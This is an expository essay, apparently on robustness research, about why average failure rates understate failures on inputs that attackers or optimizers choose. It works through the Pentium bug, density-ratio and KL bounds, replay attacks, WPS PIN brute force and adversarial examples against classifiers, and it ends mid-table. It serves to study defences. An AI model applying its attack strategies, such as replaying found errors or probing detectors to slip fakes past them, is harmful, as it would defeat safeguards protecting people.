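# Why average-case failure rates say little about inputs chosen by an adversary or an optimizer

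## Failure probabilities and the choice of inputs

A failure probability is the chance that a system gives a wrong or harmful result on a random input from ordinary use. Aviation regulators limit such probabilities for aircraft equipment, and developers of machine-learning systems report a similar measure, the error rate on a test set. A failure probability depends on which inputs make the system fail and how often those inputs occur. Someone who wants the system to fail only has to make those inputs occur more often, which can raise the failure rate many orders of magnitude above the rate in ordinary use.

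*Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham's essay on security protocols, describes a large British bank that wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it while the mainframe was busy overnight. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. Honest customers do not rewrite their cards, so any number of ordinary withdrawals could have gone through without revealing the flaw.

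### The natural distribution and the failure set

Let $X$ be the set of all inputs a system can receive. The natural distribution, $D$, gives each input the probability with which it occurs in ordinary use. The failure set, $F$, contains every input on which the system fails. The failure probability $p$ is the total weight that $D$ puts on $F$:

$$p = D(F) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_F(x)\, D(x),$$

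where $\mathbf{1}_F(x)$ is 1 if $x$ lies in $F$ and 0 if it does not. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses this formula for a neural network that looks for No Entry signs at airports, to warn pilots who are taxiing towards a restricted area. The network is deterministic: an image that it misreads once it will misread every time. All the randomness in $p$ therefore comes from what happens to be in front of the camera. (For a system that makes random choices of its own, such as a language model that samples its words, the chance of failure on $x$ replaces the 0 or 1.)

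Nobody can list $F$ for a system of any size, so engineers estimate $p$. They draw $n$ inputs independently from $D$, count the failures $k$, and take $k/n$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off this is likely to be:

$$\Pr\left(\left|\tfrac{k}{n} - p\right| > t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For a tolerance $t$ of 0.012 and at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding it, Pai calculates that 26,393 images are needed. The calculation assumes that the sample is independent and comes from $D$, but it does not depend on the network's design or the size of $X$. Pai warns that the network's miss rate may change if its inputs drift, even though the network itself stays the same.

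Confirming that a failure probability is small takes many random tests. A system with failure probability $p$ passes $n$ random tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$, roughly $e^{-np}$, which falls to 5% when $n$ reaches about $3/p$. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, apply the same rule to self-driving cars. To support a claim about the distance between crashes, a car must drive about three times that distance without one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion times, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure.

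Now take a system with a million possible inputs, all equally likely in ordinary use, that fails on exactly one of them. Its failure probability is one in a million, and a random user meets the failure once in a million uses on average. Someone who knows the bad input, and wants the failure, meets it every time. The system is the same for both people. The second has replaced $D$ with another distribution, $Q$, which puts all its weight on a single input, so that $Q(F) = 1$. (Bounds on $Q(F)$ do exist, but they need a limit on how much more weight $Q$ can give to an input than $D$ gives it.)

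### One faulty chip, several ways of choosing numbers

In 1994 users of Intel's Pentium processor learned that it divided certain pairs of numbers incorrectly. The chip looks up digits of the quotient in a table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the fault to 16 missing entries, five of which cause errors. Replacing the chips cost Intel the amount in the title. Every faulty chip had the same failure set, and the public dispute was about the input distribution $D$.

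Intel put the failure probability at about one in nine billion, assuming that all bit patterns are equally likely. This estimate was sound as an average over bit patterns. Microprocessor Report (1994) noted that it agreed with more than a trillion test cases at Intel, enough to produce over a hundred errors at that rate. IBM Research (1994) objected that people do not divide random bit patterns. The risky divisors contain a long run of ones in binary, and ordinary decimal arithmetic often produces such numbers. For example, 4.1 − 1.1 comes out slightly below 3 and has this form. IBM estimated one error per 100 million divisions for spreadsheet-like calculations.

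In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (1995) had a program add, subtract, multiply and divide at random, starting only with copies of the number 1, and counted 12 faulty divisions in 50 million. He also tried whole numbers up to 100 with a millionth subtracted from each. Tim Coe, a chip designer at another company, had meanwhile built a model of the fault and used it to find a particularly bad pair, 4195835 divided by 3145727. According to Dr. Dobb's, the Pentium returned 1.333739 instead of 1.33382045.

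| How the numbers arise | Share of divisions that go wrong |
|---|---|
| Random bit patterns (Intel) | 1 in 9 billion |
| Spreadsheet-like decimals (IBM Research) | 1 in 100 million |
| Random arithmetic starting from 1 (Pratt) | 1 in 4 million |
| Whole numbers up to 100, less a millionth (Pratt) | about 1 in 400, counting only relative errors of a millionth or more |
| Coe's pair | every one |

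Only the last row involves somebody who set out to produce a large error. The other rows show how much the rate changes when the inputs simply come from a different source. They also show how easily a change in the input distribution can be confused with a change in the amount of use. IBM's best-known figure was an error every 24 days for a typical spreadsheet user, against Intel's 27,000 years. Most of that gap comes from the amount of use, since IBM assumed 4.2 million divisions a day and Intel 1,000, a factor of 4,200. The change of distribution contributed a factor of 90.

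### Three claims that sound alike

"This system hardly ever fails" can mean any of the following.

- **It fails on few inputs:** $|F|/|X| \le \varepsilon$. This is an average over inputs in which each counts once. Intel's one in nine billion is of this kind.
- **It fails rarely in use:** $D(F) \le \varepsilon$. This is also an average over inputs, but each counts in proportion to how often it occurs. IBM was after this number.
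- **Nobody within this budget can make it fail:** for every adversary $A$ in a class $\mathcal{A}$, $\Pr[A \text{ produces an input in } F] \le \varepsilon$. The claim covers all members of the class, the cleverest included. Any probability left in it comes from random choices that the adversary or the system makes.

A system that never fails, so that $x \notin F$ for all $x \in X$, satisfies all three claims. A system that sometimes fails may satisfy some and not others. A program may crash on most random strings of characters without troubling its users, because nobody types random strings. The bank's PIN check rarely failed in use until one man learned to encode cards. A system can also satisfy the claim about adversaries even though bad inputs exist. Every password check lets in a stranger who enters the password, but the check is secure if no stranger can find the password in the attempts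 allowed. Cryptographic definitions of security have this form, with $\mathcal{A}$ limited to adversaries whose computations are feasible.

Computer scientists call a statement about the average over a distribution *average-case* and a statement about every input *worst-case*. Complexity theory, as *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026) describes it, starts from the worst case and reaches the average case by adding an assumption about how inputs are distributed. Machine learning has mostly gone the other way, from test-set averages towards the worst case, and its usual measure of robustness is a mixture. Carlini and colleagues write it as

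$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x':\, d(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right].$$

An input $x$ and its correct answer $y$ are drawn from $D$. An adversary then replaces $x$ with the most damaging $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$, and $L$ measures how wrong the system's answer $f(x')$ is. The formula takes the worst case over $x'$ but still averages over $D$, so it does not cover an adversary who also chooses $x$. A few hundred or thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but finding a maximum requires a search, and a search that finds no damaging input may have missed one.

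Random and worst-case versions of the same disturbance can have very different effects. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) compared image classifiers under random and optimized distortions. The random distortions, including snowfall, barely affected the classifiers. When an optimizer placed the snowflakes, the classifiers made confident errors, even though the snow was lighter than in the random version.

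Some researchers think worst-case robustness is too strict a requirement. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) argues that hardly any classifier could withstand every perturbation of every input, and that a low enough probability of encountering a bad one is usually sufficient. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, train classifiers to withstand most perturbations rather than all, which takes much less computation. This seems right for rain, dust and sensor noise, but it is much less reassuring when someone chooses the perturbation, because "most" refers to a distribution that this person has no reason to follow.

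### Who does the choosing

A *selector* is anything that chooses inputs for the outcome they are likely to produce. Attackers are selectors, and so are testing tools that search for failures on behalf of the system's owners. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks for such tools: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Only the last yields $p$. A tool that favours inputs likely to fail will find far more failures than ordinary use would, so it has to correct for that preference before its count can be used to estimate a failure rate.

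An optimizer can select failures without looking for them. Suppose a company uses a simulator to score a million designs, and the simulator scores all of them accurately except one, which it scores far too high. The simulator's error rate is one in a million, but the company builds the design with the highest score, which is the overrated one. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the company wants, and maximizing it selected the simulator's only error.

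An *adversary* is a selector whose aim is failure, which takes in attackers and most testing tools.

### What an adversary knows, sees and can spend

No system withstands an adversary who can do anything, including rewriting the system. A claim of security therefore comes with a *threat model*, a statement of what the adversary knows, what it may change and what resources it has. Carlini and colleagues divide threat models into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks in much the same way. Security engineers conventionally assume that the adversary knows the whole design except a small secret, such as a key. Success rates from different threat models are not comparable. For example, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and similar systems, explains that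 the success rate of a hidden trigger planted during training measures a different risk from the success rate of a printed patch that spoils a robot's performance.

The *attack budget* is the number of attempts, or the amount of computation or money, that an adversary may use. In the earlier system with one bad input in a million, an attacker who does not know which input is bad and makes $B$ different random guesses succeeds with probability $B/1{,}000{,}000$, so a thousand attempts give a 0.1% chance. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) addresses the inverse problem of how many attempts an attack needs to succeed on, say, 90% of its targets. Two attacks with the same success rate on the first attempt can need very different budgets.

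An adversary can cause more failures with the same budget if it sees how the system responds to each input. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, distinguish an *oblivious* adversary, which fixes its whole sequence of inputs in advance, from an *adaptive* one, which chooses each input after seeing the system's earlier responses. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) gives a small example in which a computer keeps one of two memory pages in a fast cache. Whenever a program requests the other page, the computer has to fetch it, which counts as a miss, and then flips a coin to decide which page to keep. An oblivious adversary cannot tell which page is in the cache, so its chance of causing $n$ misses in a row is $1/2^n$, or about one in a thousand for ten. An adaptive adversary sees the result of each flip, requests the page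 that is not in the cache, and causes a miss every time.

Ben-David and colleagues observe that adaptive and oblivious adversaries are equally strong against a deterministic system, because the oblivious one can work out all the responses beforehand. This assumes that it knows the system. Suppose instead that the attacker does not know which of a million numbered inputs is the bad one, but each harmless response reveals whether the bad input's number is higher or lower. An adaptive attacker can halve the range with every attempt and find the bad input in at most 20. An oblivious attacker with 20 random guesses has one chance in 50,000 of finding it, even though the system is deterministic.

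The word "adaptive" has a second meaning in machine learning. Carlini and colleagues use it for attacks designed around a particular defense. Such an attack may still be oblivious, with every input fixed in advance. The two meanings often appear together. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) classifies a test of one fixed perturbation against one fixed defense as non-adaptive, and argues that such a test cannot support a claim of robustness against an attacker who knows the defense or can iterate.

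In the cache example, the probability came from a coin that the oblivious adversary could not see. The chance of $B$ in a million came from the attacker's own random guessing, and it disappears if the attacker counts up from 1 instead. If the bad input is number 7, the seventh attempt is certain to succeed. Neither probability came from the natural distribution, which is all that $p$ averages over. If someone chooses the inputs strategically, what does a probability range over?

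## How far selection can raise a failure probability

Suppose a selector draws a system's inputs from a distribution $Q$ instead of $D$, the distribution in ordinary use. The *density ratio* $Q(x)/D(x)$ is how many times likelier input $x$ is under $Q$ than under $D$. An upper limit on this ratio limits how far the failure rate under $Q$ can exceed the rate under $D$.

### A limit on every input

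If the density ratio is at most $K$ at every input, then

$$Q(F) = \sum_{x \in F} Q(x) \le \sum_{x \in F} K\,D(x) = Kp.$$

This holds for every failure set of probability $p$, so nobody has to know which inputs fail.

Suppose a fifth of a self-driving car's trips take place in rain. A firm that sends the car out only in rain makes each rainy trip five times as common, so $K = 5$ and the car fails on at most $5p$ of its trips. The failure rate reaches $5p$ only if all the car's failures happen in rain. In general, restricting a system to a set of inputs with probability $a$ gives $K = 1/a$. Restricting it to the failure set gives $K = 1/p$, and the system always fails.

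A selector that knows which inputs fail can raise the failure probability from $p$ to exactly $Kp$ if $Kp \le 1$. It makes each failing input $K$ times as likely and multiplies the probability of every other input by $(1-Kp)/(1-p)$, so the probabilities still sum to 1.

The inequality can also be used to infer, from two failure rates, how much more likely some failing input must be under one distribution than under the other. Intel estimated that its faulty Pentium would fail on one in nine billion divisions of random bit patterns. In Pratt's test, which divided whole numbers reduced by a millionth, it failed on about one in 400. Some faulty division must therefore have been at least 22 million times more likely in Pratt's test than among the random inputs Intel assumed.

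In practice, a value for $K$ can come from limiting what the selector has to choose from. Let it draw $N$ inputs independently from $D$ and keep whichever one it likes. It can only keep $x$ if $x$ is among the draws, and the chance of that is

$$1 - (1 - D(x))^N \le N\,D(x).$$

So $K$ is at most $N$, whatever rule the selector uses. A selector that recognizes failures and picks one whenever the draws include one will select a failure with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which is close to $Np$ when $Np$ is small. With a thousand draws and a failure probability of one in a million per draw, this probability is about 0.1%.

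The converse nearly holds as well. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, study how many draws from one distribution a selector needs in order to imitate another. John von Neumann's method, rejection sampling, is to accept each draw $x$ with probability $Q(x)/(K\,D(x))$. Any accepted draw has exactly the distribution $Q$, and each draw has a $1/K$ chance of acceptance, so a few times $K$ draws are nearly always enough. A density ratio of 1,000 is thus worth roughly the same to a selector as a choice among a thousand ordinary inputs. (Smoothed analysis assumes an adversary with a limited density ratio, and quantilizers, a cautious kind of optimizer, impose the limit on themselves.)

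### A limit on the average log ratio

Sometimes no finite $K$ limits the ratio between two distributions at every input. Two bell curves of the same width, one shifted sideways by a tenth of a standard deviation, are almost the same. But far enough out in the tail, the shifted curve is a thousand times higher than the other, and further out it is a million times higher, so the ratio has no upper limit. Block and Polyanskiy run into the same problem when they add bell-shaped noise to an adversary's inputs.

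Statisticians often limit an average instead, most commonly the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\kappa = \sum_x Q(x) \ln\frac{Q(x)}{D(x)}.$$

This is the logarithm of the density ratio, averaged over inputs drawn from $Q$. For the two bell curves it is 0.005.

To see what $\kappa$ implies about failures, write $q$ for $Q(F)$ and sort the inputs into two groups, those that fail and those that do not. Treating each group as a single input can only lower the KL divergence, so

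$$\kappa \ge q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} = q\ln\frac{1}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1}{1-p} - h(q).$$

Here $h(q) = -q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. It is never more than $\ln 2$, and the term before it is never negative. Dropping that term and rearranging gives

$$Q(F) \le \frac{\kappa + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

*Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) proves this inequality, with logarithms to base 2, to show that a learning algorithm that retains little information about its training data cannot overfit badly. It also gives examples in which the two sides approach each other as $p$ shrinks, so the bound cannot be improved much in general for very rare failures. The bound is loose when $\kappa$ is small. For example, at $\kappa = 0$ the two distributions are identical, so $Q(F) = p$, but when $p$ is one in a million the bound is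 still 5%.

The two limits differ greatly when $p$ is one in a million. If no input is more than 7.4 times as likely as in ordinary use, the failure rate is at most 7.4 in a million. The KL bound at $\kappa = 2$ is about 0.2, or one failure in five inputs, even though $\kappa = 2$ looks like a similar restriction because the natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2.

Little of this comes from looseness in the proof. Solving the exact inequality for $q$ gives a maximum failure rate of just under 18%. To reach it, the selector takes 18% of its inputs from the failure set and the other 82% from the rest of $D$. Each failing input is then about 179,000 times more likely than in ordinary use. The logarithm of 179,000 is about 12, so the failing inputs contribute 18% of 12, or about 2.2, to the average logarithm. The remaining inputs are slightly rarer than before, which brings the average down to 2.

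Under a limit on the KL divergence $\kappa$, the selector can force failure on a few inputs and draw the others as usual. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) shows that the smallest KL divergence that makes an event of probability $p$ certain is $\ln(1/p)$. For one in a million that is 13.8, so a limit of 2 allows a certain failure about one time in seven, or slightly more often with random mixing. The required divergence grows very slowly as failures become rarer, and at one in a billion it is still only 20.7. To keep the worst-case failure probability at $\kappa = 2$ down to 1%, $p$ would have to be around $10^{-89}$.

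Dupuis and colleagues also give bounds between the two extremes. For any $\alpha > 1$,

$$Q(F) \le \left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\left(\frac{Q(x)}{D(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]\right)^{1/\alpha} p^{\,1-1/\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha \to \infty$, this bound becomes $Kp$. At $\alpha = 2$, the expectation equals the average density ratio over inputs drawn from $Q$, and the bound is the square root of the product of that average and $p$.

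| What the limit applies to | Bound on the failure rate, $p = 10^{-6}$ | Bound on the failure rate, $p = 10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at every input, at most 7.4 | 0.00074% | 0.00000074% |
| Average density ratio, at most 7.4 | 0.27% | 0.0086% |
| Average log ratio, at most 2 | 19.5% | 13% |

Because of the square root, a learner needs more data. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, calculate how many examples a classifier needs if its error must stay below $\varepsilon$ under every allowed shift of the distribution. When the class the learner searches contains a perfect classifier and the limit is of the $\alpha = 2$ kind, the number grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of the usual $1/\varepsilon$, because the ordinary error has to fall to about $\varepsilon^2$. They also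 use the fact that the worst-case error under such a limit depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error is also a best choice against the worst allowed shift. Under a limit like this, developers are right to work on lowering $p$, though they may need it to be much smaller than they thought.

For selection among $N$ draws, people often bound the failure probability using the KL divergence, although the density ratio gives a tighter bound. The same mathematics applies to "best-of-$n$" sampling, in which developers improve a language model's answers by sampling $n$ of them, scoring each and returning the one with the highest score. Researchers had long put the KL divergence of this procedure at $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this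 is only an upper limit. If the model has just two equally likely answers, for example, the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, however large $n$ gets. For $n = 1{,}000$ the formula gives 5.9, and the KL bound then allows a one-in-a-million bad answer to be returned up to 48% of the time. The density ratio is at most 1,000, which limits the bad answer to 0.1%.

### Inputs that ordinary use never produces

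All these bounds fail if the selector can build an input that $D$ never produces, as the thief who rewrote his bank card could. Such an input contributes nothing to $p$, and its density ratio is infinite. Aigner-Horev and colleagues exclude this case by defining their model so that an event with probability zero before the shift also has probability zero after it.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had the strongest defense then known against small changes to the pixels. They drew a line at a random angle across each digit. People can still read such digits, but the median number of tries needed to find an error was six, without using the classifier's internals or training data. When they altered only the background pixels, the classifier got every image wrong. These changes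 were larger than the ones its designers had trained it to withstand.

The paper recommends reducing errors on ordinary images and the share of possible images on which a classifier fails. One of its authors, Ian Goodfellow, dissents in a passage of his own. He thinks the volume of errors is mostly irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether an attacker can find errors easily and repeat them. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. Most undefended classifiers get the resulting images wrong, but these images have zero volume in the space of all images, so random sampling would never land on one and a measured $p$ would not reflect these errors.

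People need no expertise to find inputs outside the natural distribution. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that had fooled a phone app for recognizing hot dogs, posted by Twitter users who presumably knew nothing about its design. Some were ordinary photographs, such as a granola bar or a traffic cone. Another showed a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, which was probably rare in the training data.

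### Blind and guided search

A six-digit combination lock has a million settings, so someone who tries them blindly needs up to a million attempts. If the lock is worn and each dial clicks at its correct digit, they need at most ten attempts per dial, or 60 in all. The chance that a random setting opens the lock is one in a million in both cases.

An ordinary combination lock gives feedback on every attempt, but a failed attempt rules out only one setting. If the lock also clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct digit, a thief can detect partial success and solve each dial separately. With $m$ dials of ten digits, the search takes up to $10^m$ attempts without clicks and up to $10m$ with them, so each extra dial multiplies the first number by ten and adds only ten to the second.

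WiFi Protected Setup, a standard for joining devices to home wireless networks, let a device join by sending an eight-digit PIN. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), a notice from a US centre that tracks software flaws, an attacker could tell from the router's error messages whether the first four digits were right. The last digit was a checksum of the others, so the attacker needed at most 10,000 tries for the first half and 1,000 for the second. The notice compares this total of 11,000 with 100 million for eight unknown digits. The checksum reduces the number of tries by a factor of ten, and the error messages reduce it by a further factor of about 900.

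Many routers put no limit on wrong guesses. One manufacturer, Technicolor, told the CERT Coordination Center that its devices locked for five minutes after five wrong PINs, and that trying every PIN would take about eight days. At the same pace, an attacker without the feedback would have needed nearly 20 years. The lockout slowed guessing, but finding the PIN took too few attempts for the delay to protect the device.

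With feedback, a selector can reach a density ratio much larger than its number of attempts. A selector that picks among 60 random settings has a density ratio of at most 60. The thief at the clicking lock also makes 60 attempts, but he finds the one correct setting every time, so his density ratio is a million. The rule that $N$ draws give a ratio of at most $N$ doesn't apply to him because it assumes that all the draws come independently from $D$, and his later attempts depend on what he heard during the earlier ones.

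### Replaying a failure

An attacker without feedback to guide the search can still keep trying random inputs. The chance of at least one failure in $N$ independent draws from $D$ is again $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a million, this chance reaches 63% after a million draws, rather than 100%, because random draws repeat some inputs and miss others. ASR@N, the share of targets on which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds, follows the same formula if every target has the same $p$ and the attempts are independent.

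The formula describes the search for a first failure. An attacker who can recognize that failure has no reason to keep drawing at random, because in a deterministic system the same input will fail every time. The table compares the expected number of failures for an attacker who keeps drawing at random with the number for one who replays the first failure found.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures, always random | Expected failures, with replay |
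|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 | about 370,000 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 10 | about 9 million |

Goodfellow's argument in *A Research Agenda* (2019) centres on replay, in which an attacker finds a mistake and submits the same input again. Machine-learning theory usually assumes that test inputs are independent and come from the same distribution as the training data. Most research on attacks had dropped the assumption of a shared distribution but kept independence, which replay also violates. In Goodfellow's example, a classifier gets 2% of ordinary images wrong and an attacker may submit 10,000 images. The attacker needs about 50 ordinary images to find a mistake, then submits it for the remaining 9,950, which raises the error rate to 99.51%.

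Reducing the ordinary error rate lengthens the search, since the attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average. Goodfellow calculates that the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000 to keep its error rate under this attack at 5%. He doubts that any classifier can do so well on many tasks, and even then the attacker would eventually find an error if the system stayed in service long enough. This seems too dismissive of low error rates, because a search two hundred times longer matters a great deal when attempts cost money or the owner repairs faults as they are found. But a lower error rate only delays the attacker and does not limit the damage once the search succeeds.

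Making the system's answers random is only a partial remedy. If the correct answer to some input is not the system's most probable one, it comes up at most half the time, so an attacker who finds that input can repeat it and cause an error on at least half of the attempts. Goodfellow proposes systems that keep changing while in use. His simplest version, offered as a demonstration, remembers every input and refuses to answer any of them twice, so replaying a known mistake does not raise the error rate above its ordinary level. But a spam filter built this way would refuse to judge the second copy of an honest e-mail sent to two people. An attacker could also get around the rule by changing the input slightly each time, or by collecting thousands of different mistakes on a private copy of the system and using each one once.

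### What to know besides the failure probability

Estimating an attacker's chance of success from $p$ requires knowing how large a density ratio the attacker can reach, what each attempt reveals, and whether an input that causes a failure once will do so again. Goodfellow gives two cases in which the answers differ widely. In the first, an intruder wears patterned glasses to fool the face-recognition system at a guarded entrance. Each failed attempt may end in arrest, so the intruder cannot practise there, and a low success rate for such glasses deters the attack. In the second, the same system is on sale, so the intruder's organization can buy a copy and practise at home. A low success rate then protects the entrance only a little, by forcing the organization to find a recruit whose face works with some pair of glasses.

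The other case is a detector of faked images that lets through 1% of fakes. A propagandist can upload fakes from anonymous accounts at no risk and see which ones the detector flags. Almost any damaging picture will do, so about a hundred uploads should produce one that passes. He can then spread that picture widely, and it will be more convincing than if the detector had never existed.

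## Why rare errors can lie close to most inputs

The propagandist could try a hundred fakes because almost any damaging picture would do. Another attacker may need one particular picture to pass, and may only be able to alter it slightly. That attacker's chances depend on how far the picture is from the nearest input on which the detector fails. Averaged over ordinary inputs, this distance is

$$d(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\min_{x'\in F} \lVert x-x'\rVert\right].$$

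The failure probability $p$ measures the size of the failure set, and $d(F)$ measures how far away it is. A small set can be close to nearly all inputs. Fire hydrants cover a tiny fraction of a city's ground, but most houses have one nearby because the hydrants are spread out. When inputs consist of hundreds of numbers, even a single compact patch of errors can be close to most inputs.

An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a machine-learning system fail. Most research concerns a narrower kind, in which a change too small for people to notice makes a classifier mislabel an image it had labeled correctly.

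### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, asked whether geometry alone could produce such errors. In their task, each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and every position on a sphere is equally likely. The classifier must identify which sphere a point is on, which its distance from the centre always determines.

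A neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Researchers then started from random points on the inner sphere and repeatedly moved each one in the direction that most increased the network's error. After every step they put the point back on the sphere, so it remained an input that ordinary use could produce, with the same correct answer. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

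The squares of the $n$ coordinates of a point on a unit sphere add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.045 when $n = 500$. If we call any direction north, almost every point lies within a few multiples of 0.045 of the equator. This is called *concentration of measure*. Suppose a classifier fails only on a cap around the north pole that covers a millionth of the surface. Heights above the equator closely follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.045, so the cap begins 4.75 standard deviations up, at a height of 0.21. A typical point is therefore roughly 0.21 from the cap. On a sphere in three dimensions, a cap that covers the same fraction of the surface has a radius of 0.002, and the average point is 1.33 away.

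A cap is the best shape a defender could hope for, because no other set of the same size has a greater average distance from the rest of the sphere. For any classifier with failure probability $p$ on the inner sphere, the average distance is therefore at most about

$$d(F) \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share $p$ of its area still to come.

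| Failure probability | Greatest average distance to an error, $n = 500$ |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.31 |

Reducing the failure probability from one in a million to one in a trillion increases the distance to the errors by only about 50%. Doubling that distance from 0.21 would require a failure probability of about one in $10^{21}$.

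The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to this maximum. The simplest design shows how a classifier can be almost always right and still have large faults. It rotates the input, computes a weighted sum of the squared coordinates, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$, and answers "outer sphere" if the sum exceeds 1. It makes no errors if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, more than 60% of the weights were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. A random point's length is spread over all 500 directions, so the effects of weights that are too high and too low cancel out. An adversary moves the point towards an axis whose weight is too high, which shrinks the other coordinates until their weights do little to offset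 the excess.

Trained on 50 million points, the same network learned every weight correctly and had no errors. The theorem limits the distance to errors only when errors exist.

### The same result for strings of bits

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, proved a matching result for random strings of $n$ bits, where distance is the number of bits flipped. For any classifier that is wrong on 1% of strings, an adversary who may flip about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits of each string can raise the error rate to at least 50%, and $2.34\sqrt{n}$ flips are enough to raise it to 99%. For strings of 10,000 bits, these are 117 and 234 flips.

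The counterpart of the cap is the set of strings with unusually many ones. A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The 1% with the most ones have at least 5,117, so a typical string is 117 flips away. If the classifier were wrong on only one string in a million, the adversary would need about 238 flips, still under 2.5% of the bits, to reach a 50% error rate.

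The proof counts a changed input as an adversarial example only if the classifier gets it wrong. Some researchers instead count any changed input that changes the classifier's answer, and others count any that gets an answer that would have been wrong for the original. The three definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original and the change is too small to alter the correct answer. If the change does alter the correct answer, even a perfect classifier can have "adversarial examples" under the last two definitions, because its answer should change too.

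### Photographs are not spread like points on a sphere

In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) prove a similar theorem for images, but they count every possible image of a given size equally. Nearly all of those images look like television static, so we can infer little about photographs from the theorem.

Real images vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues used this to build two hypothetical failure sets for handwritten digits, each with a flat boundary. The first set's boundary cut across a direction in which the digits vary a lot. The set contained 1% of the digits, and the rest were an average distance of 6.59 from it. The second set's boundary cut across a direction in which the digits hardly vary. This set contained only 0.01% of the digits, but the average distance to it was 0.084, nearly 80 times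 shorter. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than an error rate that low requires.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general way to measure how robust a classifier could be on a given collection of images. They look for a set that contains a given share of the images and grows as little as possible when expanded to include every image within the adversary's reach. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they let the adversary change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Their best set grew from about 6% of the images to 18%. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched only sets with flat boundaries and found one that grew from 5.2% to 6.3%.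 A classifier that is wrong on about 5% of these photographs could therefore, in principle, withstand such changes on almost 94% of them.

This is good evidence that concentration is not the main reason image classifiers are fragile. It does not show that anyone can train the robust classifier, since constructing it from the set requires knowing the right answer for every other image. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the real limit also depends on the images' labels. On the spheres, the failure probability $p$ gave a fair estimate of the distance to the nearest error, but on photographs, errors of the same total size may be near or far.

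### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after an attack has searched for the most damaging small change to each one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 entries on the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The newest entry dates from 2024, so the leaderboard's records were still unbeaten in July 2026.

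| Test | Allowed change per pixel value | Best robust accuracy | Same classifier, unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
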